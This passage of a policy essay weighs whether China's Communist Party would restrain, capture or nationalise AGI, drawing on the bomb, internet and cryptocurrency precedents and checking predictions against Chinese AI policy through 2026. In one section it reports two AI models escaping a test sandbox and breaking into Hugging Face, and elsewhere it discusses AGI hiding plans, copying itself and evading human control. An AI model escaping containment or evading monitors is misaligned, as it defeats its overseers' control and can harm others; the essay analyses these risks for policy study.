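| Sites and people | A few closed sites, thousands of staff | Networks everywhere, few gateways | Mines and computers in many countries | A few large data centres, hundreds of researchers per company |
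| Who uses it | The top leadership | Hundreds of millions of people | Anyone | Potentially everyone |
| Does it carry speech? | No | Yes | Hardly | Yes, and it composes the speech |
| Can people copy it? | The design, but not the uranium | The software, but not the audience | Yes | Yes, once they have the model's file |
| Can it act alone? | No | No | Only by following fixed rules | Possibly |
| Who pays | The state | Advertisers and customers | Traders and investors | Customers and investors, with state help |
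| Sign of success | An explosion | Number of users | Price | No agreed test |

### Training and public use

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The best chips are a bottleneck, as enriched uranium was for the bomb. American export limits have made these chips scarcer for China, as the Soviet withdrawal of aid did with nuclear supplies.

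Few organisations can compete at this level. In March 2023 Kou Gang, a professor at a finance university, complained that work on large models in China had become a contest among a few institutions that imitated one another more than they cooperated. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* includes his remarks in its round-up of proposals at China's annual political meetings. The teams are also small. Far fewer people wrote DeepSeek's main papers than worked on China's first satellite, although those papers do not list the people who made the company's chips or supplied its electricity.

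Every bomb needed its own enriched uranium, but a finished AI model is a file of weights that anyone who has it can copy in the time a download takes. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, so the authorities could restrict a model inside China after its release, but they could not recall it from computers abroad. Chinese companies have published many of their best models anyway, and some state researchers want more models released openly. The Chinese Academy of Sciences once helped to build the bomb in secret, but its journal has published *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which makes their case.

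AGI research also differs from the bomb in how it is funded. The bomb program earned no money, and Mao could keep it going through a famine by ordering others to go without. Private AI companies depend on customers and investors, and sales of their current products fund research towards AGI. If the Party slowed that research by putting pressure on the companies, it would also hurt the chatbots and factory software that it wants people to use.

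AGI also has no equivalent of the explosion on 16 October 1964, which left no doubt that China had the bomb. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, written in March 2026, explains that Chinese researchers and executives mean different things by the term, often even within the same company. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), measures progress with Tong Tong, a simulated child. Tong Tong began in a small room with toys, moved to a three-bedroom flat with a simulated family, and now solves problems among the residents of a virtual town. Zhu calls it the first AGI agent, and says that most people at companies who talk about AGI are using the word to raise money.

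Without an agreed test for AGI, there may be no particular day on which a company must ask permission to build it or the Politburo must decide whether to allow it. The lack of a test also makes boasting easier. During the Great Leap Forward, officials reported impossible harvests, a practice known as "launching a satellite." The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era* compares this to a claim that China had 4,311 leading AI enterprises by the end of 2024. The criticism is fair for company counts but weaker for the models, because foreigners can download and test many of them, while nobody could check Mao's harvests that way.

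### One listener at a time

A chatbot answers one person at a time, which may be part of why the CAC relaxed its rules in 2023. Censors on older platforms cared most about posts connected with crowds, and a private answer does little to gather one. A student who gets an accurate answer about the killings of 1989 learns what happened, but not how many other students know it too. On Weibo, she could see that from the number of reposts. According to a New York Times article in The Star, Chinese regulators watch an app more closely if they think it has more influence on public opinion.

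However, the Party also interferes with private conversation. The Carnegie Endowment describes a man who joked to a colleague on WeChat about a remark Xi had made on immortality. The message stayed visible on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it. Regulators have also begun to address software that talks to one user at a time. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic AI" that could place heavy new duties on companies that make companion chatbots.

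If a hundred million people ask the same model about a bank failure and get similar answers, the model has the reach of a national broadcaster, even though each of them thinks of the conversation as private. The state can also exploit this reach. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* argues that Chinese regulation has made DeepSeek's model an ideal tool for "public opinion guidance", the Party's term for steering what people think.

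AI agents could also address crowds directly. One person could direct thousands of agents that open accounts, write posts and argue with anyone who replies, and the state security ministry already worries about mass-produced, human-sounding text. Inside China those posts would still have to pass through Weibo, WeChat or another licensed company, so the censors would have far more work but would keep their control point. The one-to-one argument is a good explanation of why the Party tolerates chatbots, but it would not apply to an AGI that could run its own campaigns.

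### What people infer from the bomb

Zhu is the best-known Chinese user of the weapons analogy. In March 2023 he proposed to a national advisory body that China treat AGI as today's "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and said its influence was equivalent to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. He concluded that the state should plan research, companies and investment funds together. His own institute would presumably have gained from such a plan. At the same meetings, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, drew a different lesson from ChatGPT. He wanted a big technology company to team up with a research institute, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, and the state to support several open-source projects.

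Jiao and Sun call the bomb a model for fields that China must win, but they are more interested in foreign dependence. They quote Mao as saying in 1960 that it was excellent of Khrushchev not to provide advanced technology, because the debt would have been very hard to repay. Chinese readers could easily apply his remark to American chips.

In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a study for the science ministry, Li and Yang (2025) examine Stargate, an American project to build enormous data centres. They see Stargate as a joint effort by government, companies and researchers to speed up AGI and preserve American dominance. But they recommend that China recruit talent abroad, fund a variety of approaches and help companies grow, which seems closer to the early 863 Program than to China's nuclear weapons program.

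Foreigners have drawn on several parts of nuclear history as precedents for AGI. The US commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI was thinking of the race to build the first bomb. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) suggests that AI could change warfare as much as nuclear weapons did, but that the Party's own controls will probably be the biggest obstacle to Chinese success. Two months after the commission's proposal, the Chinese army's own newspaper published Rong and Hu's essay *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025).

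Amodei prefers a comparison with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. In a passage quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, he imagines democracies gaining a military lead through AI and sharing its benefits with countries that support them. Tegmark cites nuclear power stations, whose builders must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. He wants AGI developers to provide a similar number before they may proceed.

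The bomb is a useful guide to how leaders behave when they fear a rival's weapon, but less useful for judging how much they lose by coming second. China was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, and its small arsenal still gave it some protection against the others. If AGI worked the same way, Beijing could let the Americans go first and catch up later. But many American policymakers believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. If Chinese leaders come to share that belief, they will be under more pressure to hurry than Mao was.

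### Will the Party avoid what it cannot control?

Tegmark's argument for expecting restraint has three steps:

1. The Party avoids technologies that it cannot control.
2. Nobody can control AGI.
3. Therefore the Party will avoid AGI.

The Party's record supports only a weaker version of the opening claim. It banned cryptocurrency trading, but it accepted an internet filter that some people could bypass and let Weibo grow for four years. When it has wanted a technology enough, it has usually settled for partial control. Tegmark could reply that a few people reading foreign news did not endanger the Party's rule, whereas a single uncontrolled AGI might end it. That is a fair reply, but it depends on whether AGI is uncontrollable and whether Chinese leaders think so.

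Leaders' beliefs matter more for a prediction, because leaders could build an uncontrollable system while sincerely believing they can control it. Tegmark's own evidence on this is a story he heard from Elon Musk and repeats in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). Musk supposedly told senior Chinese officials in early 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of the Party. Some of them had never thought about it, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

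The story is second-hand, and its ending does not match the record. China had regulated algorithms before 2023, and that year's chatbot rules were mainly about political content and false statements. If the conversation did take place, it suggests that some senior officials had not considered the possibility of losing control of AI, so it is hardly evidence that they thought this inevitable.

As early as 2021, Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-authored a paper on the risks of AGI and the technical measures needed to control it, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Gao treated control as an engineering problem that people could work on. Officials who take advice from scientists like him will probably hear that AGI is dangerous but that controlling it may be possible.

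Chinese documents about "controllable" AI are easy to misread as further evidence. In May 2021 Huawei, an institute of the Academy of Sciences and a development zone in Wuhan announced plans for a platform to support what CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* translates as "autonomously controllable AGI". The Chinese phrase, *zizhu kekong*, normally describes technology that a foreign supplier cannot cut off, and has little to do with whether the AI would obey the people running it. The word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and China Media Project warns Western researchers not to assume that Chinese companies share their understanding of AI safety.

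Some Chinese experts clearly do mean loss of human control. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from a Tsinghua University research centre, lists it among the dangers that the two countries should discuss. The collection calls for joint risk assessments and channels for reporting incidents, which make sense only if people can manage the danger. It does not argue that China should stop because of the danger.

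Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees with him to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He may well be right that no convincing plan exists, but he also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI smarter than people could take over, yet expect to keep control of it. If well-informed Americans can accept the danger and still want to race, members of the Politburo can too. Tegmark's argument therefore works better as advice to the Party than as a prediction of what it will do, though a serious accident with a Chinese system might make the prediction more accurate.

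### Will the Party capture AGI as it captured the internet?

The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. Whenever a technology has threatened the Party, the Party has brought it under control and put it to use.
2. AGI is another technology of this kind.
3. Therefore the Party will bring AGI under control.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that people had wrongly predicted China would limit the internet's growth for fear of losing power. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building rules and technical systems that limit what AGI may do within China.

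The experience of current AI companies partly supports her view. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* finds that DeepSeek's success brought more government involvement in its work, as success did for earlier Chinese platforms. According to CEPA's *Watch Out Russia and China*, a state fund also took stakes in Weibo and in ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Party can also change course with little notice. *Welcome to ChatCCP* recalls that in 2021 state media called video games "spiritual opium" and regulators told the companies to worry less about profit, and it suggests that Xi could treat generative AI the same way.

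Language models have also turned out to be easier to censor than some people expected. In 2023 Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, quoted by Democracy Digest, said that because the models make unpredictable statements, they set the Party's wish to control information against its wish to lead in AI. Three years later, Chinese companies sell capable models that avoid most forbidden subjects. Official narratives even seem to persist when other developers build on these models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested products built this way and found that their developers struggled to remove the narratives. This helps the Party as long as it wants what training instilled, but a model's makers might find an unwanted tendency just as hard to remove.

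The Party has not always succeeded. Cryptocurrency traders moved abroad and miners kept operating in secret, and the weapons programme lost some of its best people to the Party's own investigators. Citizens also adapt. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, accepts that AI can strengthen autocrats but expects activists to use it too, and to change their behaviour once they learn what the state is watching for.

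A more serious weakness is the assumption that AGI belongs with the earlier technologies. The Party has never had to control a machine that could form its own plans and might hide them. It gained control of the earlier technologies by putting pressure on people. Sina's managers were afraid of losing a licence, and Charles Xue was afraid of prison. The machines did what their operators wanted, and Sina's servers deleted whatever Sina told them to delete. Bitcoin comes closest to an exception, since it runs without anyone in charge, but it only carries out rules that people wrote in advance.

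The nearest precedent for controlling an AGI may be the Party's treatment of its nuclear weapons scientists. The Party needed people who knew more than its officials did and whose loyalty it could not be sure of. It isolated them in Qinghai, kept files on them, assigned political officers to them and had other experts check their work before a test. Engineers might do something similar with an AGI by keeping it off the internet, recording its actions and using other models to examine its output. But unlike a physicist, an AGI might be able to copy itself onto another computer, and it would have no salary, family or reputation to lose. The Party's misjudgments of scientists usually harmed the scientist or his project, but misjudging an AGI could do much more damage, and officials might notice it too late to respond.

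The Party might still keep control of AGI, but its past successes are little evidence that it would. Schaefer is probably right about the companies, which the Party can capture as it captured Sina. That will be enough if AGI does what its owner tells it, but otherwise the Party will control managers who cannot control the system.

### Could the state ban AGI and build its own?

The Party banned private cryptocurrency business and built blockchains and a digital currency under its own supervision. Tegmark's plan to hold back AGI while promoting "tool AI" is quite similar.

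The state could remove the part of bitcoin it feared, payment without an operator, and still have a working way to pay. This would be harder with AGI, because the same ability to plan and carry out almost any kind of work would make it both valuable and dangerous. If the state built an equally capable AGI itself, it would no longer depend on private companies for one, but its engineers would have just as much trouble making it obey as private engineers would.

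The state also has no strong AI developer of its own to replace the private companies, which make most of China's strongest models. The closest candidate is BIGAI, which Zhu founded in 2020 with support from the Beijing government and the science ministry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts some 30 leading scientists at BIGAI who were educated at American and British universities. But BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models, and instead tries to get broad abilities from small amounts of data. Zhu defended this choice in a January 2025 speech (translated by CSET as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*) by arguing that China should explore several routes at once. If language models reach a dead end, the Party may be glad that it supported him.

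The state would lose far more by banning those companies' work than by banning bitcoin mining. It would have to replace the money they get from customers and investors, and persuade their researchers to work for the state. Taking over the companies would be easier than replacing them, and in some respects the state already treats them as part of a national project. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards, and firms such as Alibaba are expected to put breakthroughs to use on a large scale.

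A narrower ban is more plausible. The Party could forbid private companies to train or publish the most powerful models and reserve that work for a supervised project, while ordinary AI products stayed on sale. Officials could look for illegal training by tracking chips and electricity use, much as they looked for bitcoin mines. They would need to be more thorough, though. Bitcoin mines were still running in Xinjiang years after the ban, which did the Party little harm, but if Tegmark is right about AGI, a single hidden project could bring the Party down.

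## What the precedents predict, checked against Chinese AI policy since 2025

No single precedent fits AGI, but together the older cases suggest six predictions about Chinese AI policy. Events from mid-2025 to the start of December 2026 have already tested some of them.

| Prediction | Case behind it | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development continues, and limits fall on public use | Internet filtering; the 2023 chatbot rules | A halt to training powerful models, or a cap on it | Supported |
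| Rules tighten after mass adoption, not before | Weibo, 2009–13 | Binding rules on a product before most people can use it | Contradicted |
| Bans come only with a state substitute | Cryptocurrency and the digital yuan | A ban on a whole kind of AI, with no state-run replacement | Not yet testable |
| Lagging behind rivals softens the rules | The 2023 chatbot rules | New burdens on companies while China clearly trails | Contradicted |
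| A perceived security emergency brings work under direct state command | The bomb programme and its 1962 commission | Leaders see an emergency and leave private companies in charge | Not yet testable |
| Shielding fails if the top leader turns against it | The purge of weapons staff, 1969–71 | Xi turns on AI companies or researchers, and their protection holds | Not yet testable |

Anyone who draws up such a list now already knows most of the record, so the failures are more informative than the successful prediction, which deserves only modest credit.

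### Rules, plans and speeches

Regulators can punish a Chinese company for breaking the rules on labelling AI content, but not for missing a target in AI Plus. The main documents and statements since mid-2025 differ a good deal in legal force:

| Date | Document or event | Force |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI Plus, from the State Council | Instructs ministries and local governments |
| September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect | Binding on companies |
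| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–30 | Directs government policy and spending |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Official guidance |
| July 2026 | Rules on human-like AI services take effect | Binding on companies |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Statement, though officials treat it as direction |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin's article | Statement by one minister |
| September 2026 | New edition of the CAC's safety framework | Voluntary guidance |
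| November 2026 | *Qiushi*'s warning of an "intelligence explosion" | Article in a Party journal |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding |

The guidelines on agents are not binding rules, although The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and say users should keep the final decision. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) gives their title in translation as "Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents". Chinese ministries normally use "opinions" for policy instructions, not for rules with penalties attached.

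The five-year plan calls for deeper use of AI in the economy and government. Yang Jianlei quotes this passage in the June 2026 issue of *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine from *Qiushi*'s publisher. He adds that China should draw on its "new whole-nation system", the official term for state-led mobilisation behind a national goal. That phrase appears in his commentary, not in the quoted passage, so it is weak evidence that the plan orders a mobilisation for AI.

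The Shenzhen talks produced even less in writing. Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November has one sentence from Xi on AI, saying the two countries should coordinate to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. It also says Trump listed superintelligence alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution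 at APEC summit*.

The *Qiushi* article, published on 16 November, has no legal force either. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article's term for an intelligence explosion usually means that AI quickly improves beyond human ability, but some Chinese readers took it more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

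Chen Yixin had put political security first two months earlier and, according to AFP's report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, did not call for slowing AI down. Chen runs the ministry that counters spying and subversion, so one would expect him to have this order of priorities. It does not show that the whole Politburo shares it.

### How far Chinese models trail

Two of the predictions depend on how far China is behind the United States. The best-supported estimate is some months, though a more exact figure would depend heavily on the test. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, and that China is "always months behind" on general tests of ability. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Mint in September that they trailed by months or more.

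At a conference in Beijing in January, Yao Shunyu of Tencent gave one reason the gap persists. Once someone has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months and with few chips. They are less willing to work on problems such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after training, because nobody knows whether a solution exists. A company that waits for proof will stay behind even if its engineers are just as good. Yao also worried about China's ability to make lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates the discussion.

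Yang also acknowledges that China still depends on others for the best training chips, that foreign companies dominate the main software for building models, and that Chinese researchers have grown used to "follower-style innovation". The gap may widen, because Washington restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers on 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Remote access can let a company rent chips abroad that it cannot import.

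A gap of months hardly matters for a factory that wants to inspect parts with AI, but it could matter a lot if one side's models find software flaws that the other side cannot yet find. Qian thinks Americans fear losing the race less because of test results than because they mistake things like Chinese plans and resources for achievements. Chinese leaders act on their own estimate of the gap, which may be wrong in similar ways.

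### Two readings of what Beijing wants

Analysts disagree about whether the Party is trying to reach AGI. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had become central to state planning. He traces the goal to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for mathematical models and theory for "general" AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the field's uncharted frontier. Beijing's city government, one of BIGAI's backers, issued measures in 2023 that called for new paths to AGI. Shanghai named subfields of AGI in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to seize the lead in AI.

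Johnson sees AI Plus as the next step, because it links advanced models to national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He argues that the Party can pursue both AGI and ordinary applications. In his view, wide use of AI brings growth and political support, while frontier research frees China from foreign suppliers.

The city measures are Johnson's best evidence, since they name AGI as a goal and offer money and computing power for it. His reading of the national documents depends more on the ambiguous word *tongyong* ("general"). In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general" and industry-specific large models. "General" there means "not specialised", so an ordinary chatbot would qualify. Johnson also concedes that Xi's 2018 speech never used the term AGI.

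Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the opposite view in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They found that top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and they saw no sign of spending on the scale of a Manhattan Project. They took AI Plus at face value, as a plan to get businesses and officials to use AI.

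Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want Washington to cooperate with Beijing on safety, and they accuse American companies of using the Chinese threat to resist regulation. Those views do not make them wrong. However, the lack of a publicly known Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mao's government decided to build the atomic bomb in 1955 and told the public almost nothing about it for years.

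Company leaders have become more openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the central government better than Johnson, who is better on the companies and some city governments. Beijing provides computing centres, standards and political encouragement, while companies decide how much effort to put into AGI. Johnson's reading would be more convincing if the state took scarce chips from paying customers and gave them to one research project, but he reports nothing like that.

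### Development has continued

Xi has said he wants both speed and safety. In his July speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website said that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability.

An accident soon tested that position in a small way. On 24 July the same website published an article by Zhong Yan about two OpenAI models that had escaped their isolated environment earlier that month, during a test of their hacking ability, and broken into Hugging Face, where developers share models. Zhong compared the models to pupils who leave the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. He explained why a capable system might do harm without any malice, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, and said more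 and more people considered the risk real. Zhong concluded that the solution was to govern AI faster, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use it.

So the Party's main theoretical website published something close to Tegmark's argument, with a recent accident as an example, and the advice was still to carry on. But the accident happened to an American company, and Zhong blamed it partly on lax American regulation. An accident at Alibaba or DeepSeek would be a harder test of the Party's willingness to carry on.

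The binding AI rules issued or brought into force since mid-2025 govern what reaches the public, and neither they nor recent court rulings stop companies from training more powerful models. Companies must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in file metadata, and must limit human-like chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Courts have restricted how employers use AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) reports that one court recently ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man because AI had taken over his job.

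Some Chinese writers want controls that begin earlier. In the *People's Daily* on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, called for safety requirements at every stage from research to retirement, with special monitoring and audit records for high-risk systems. This is only one academic's proposal, but if regulators adopted it and could refuse permission for a training run, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

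A New York Times opinion article of 23 November forecast that Beijing would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed the forecast as fiction and credited China's progress to sensible policy. Global Times is a Party newspaper and would almost certainly have rejected the forecast whether or not it was sound. The record so far cannot settle the matter, because the forecast is about what Beijing will do later (the New York Times headline includes the words "just wait").

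### Some rules came before the crowds

Weibo grew for four years before the authorities disciplined its most popular users. Regulation of human-like AI services also followed their release. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off custom human-like agents they already offered as the rules of 15 July 2026 approached. Labelling requirements also came after people had begun sharing AI-generated pictures and text.

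Chatbots do not fit the pattern, because since 2023 companies have needed approval before offering them to the public, even for a new model with no users. The guidelines on agents also came early, while the government was still urging businesses to adopt agents. The guidelines alone would be weak evidence because, unlike the chatbot approval system, they are not binding.

The CAC may have avoided repeating Weibo's pattern because it had learned from that case and, by 2023, had staff who understood the technology. The record better fits a weaker prediction that regulators set basic political conditions at the start and add more restrictions when a popular product causes trouble. That would give an AGI developer less time to grow unsupervised than Sina had.

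### No ban to test

The Party has not banned any broad kind of AI since mid-2025, so it has not had to replace one. The rules on human-like services restrict certain designs but do not outlaw chatbots.

The Party has restricted foreign AI services, and Wang reports that censors removed articles that urged the government to allow them or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". But the substitutes come from private Chinese companies. The same happened with foreign websites, so the older record is less consistent than the cryptocurrency case suggests. After the authorities blocked Twitter in 2009, users had almost no substitute for a few weeks, and then a private one, Weibo, appeared.

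If the Party banned private work on the most powerful models, the cryptocurrency case suggests that a state laboratory would be ready to continue it. The state could staff and equip that laboratory with the companies' own researchers and computers, in which case the ban would be hard to distinguish from an emergency takeover.

### Behind, but not left alone

Regulators softened the chatbot rules in 2023, when China had nothing to match ChatGPT. China still trailed in 2025 and 2026, yet companies had to start labeling content and limiting human-like services, and some of their researchers needed permission to travel. This suggests that lagging behind does not reliably soften the rules.

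Defenders of the prediction could say that leaders' confidence matters more than test scores, and that DeepSeek's R1 had restored that confidence. The Carnegie Endowment did see the labelling rules as an early sign of tightening. But if the tightening is the only evidence of confidence, this defence could fit almost any outcome. Independent evidence also suggests that officials knew China was behind. Chen called for independence in key technologies, including advanced chips, and Yang could discuss China's weaknesses openly in a Party magazine.

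The gap may still protect the training of models and help explain why China has no broad AI law. The State Council began work on one in 2023, and in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into such legislation. A government that finished its chatbot rules in three months could probably have moved faster. But a law has to settle questions that ministries can leave out of their rules, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay comes from fear of slowing the companies down.

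Falling behind therefore makes officials, at most, less willing to adopt rules that would slow AI research. They continue to restrict products and people.

### Would an emergency bring a takeover?

Chen's article comes closest to an official expression of alarm. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition. He warned that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which are unusually good at finding software flaws, posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He also wrote that the war between the United States and Iran had shown that the side with better technology has the advantage on the battlefield.

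Chen described a threat that Mao might have recognised, but his remedies were closer government oversight and Chinese-made technology, according to Mint and AFP. He did not propose a commission like Zhou Enlai's. China's leaders have not publicly called the situation an emergency, and the Shenzhen meeting makes it harder to claim that they see one. China and the United States agreed there to draw up an action plan for steadier relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

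Xi's support for open-source AI also suggests that he does not yet see models the way he sees weapons. He has urged other countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If the government thought of model weights as it once thought of enriched uranium, it would not encourage companies to give them away. The draft limits on exporting advanced models may be a sign of change, though they may instead be meant to protect commercial secrets.

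The state could start taking command without announcing it, so outsiders would have to look for indirect evidence, such as well-known researchers who stop publishing, companies that stop releasing their best models, or large data centres with no customers. Any one of these would have innocent explanations. Companies also keep good models private to make money, for example. Seeing all of them together soon after a cyberattack or a fight over Taiwan would be much stronger evidence.

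### Protection that depends on Xi

Chinese AI companies have only Xi's approval and their own usefulness to protect them, without the kind of protection Zhou gave the weapons scientists. Wang thinks their founders understand how little this guarantees. While American executives talk freely about redesigning society, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree says he builds humanoid robots because it makes money.

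Critics of the technology have no such protection. The law professor Lao Dongyan warned that mass surveillance and a proposed national internet ID would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Her case is weak evidence of how the state would treat an AI engineer, because it wanted nothing from her that it could not get elsewhere.

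Xi has not turned against AI, so nobody knows whether the companies' position would survive if he did. Unlike the scientists of the 1960s, they do have a law meant to promote the private sector. China passed it in April 2025, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say it promised stronger protection for business rights. Less than a year later, the authorities reportedly barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country while they examined the company's sale to Meta. The law does not exempt companies from security reviews, so the Manus case does not prove the law worthless. But any company that fell out of favour would probably face the same kind of review, and the officials in charge would answer to Xi.
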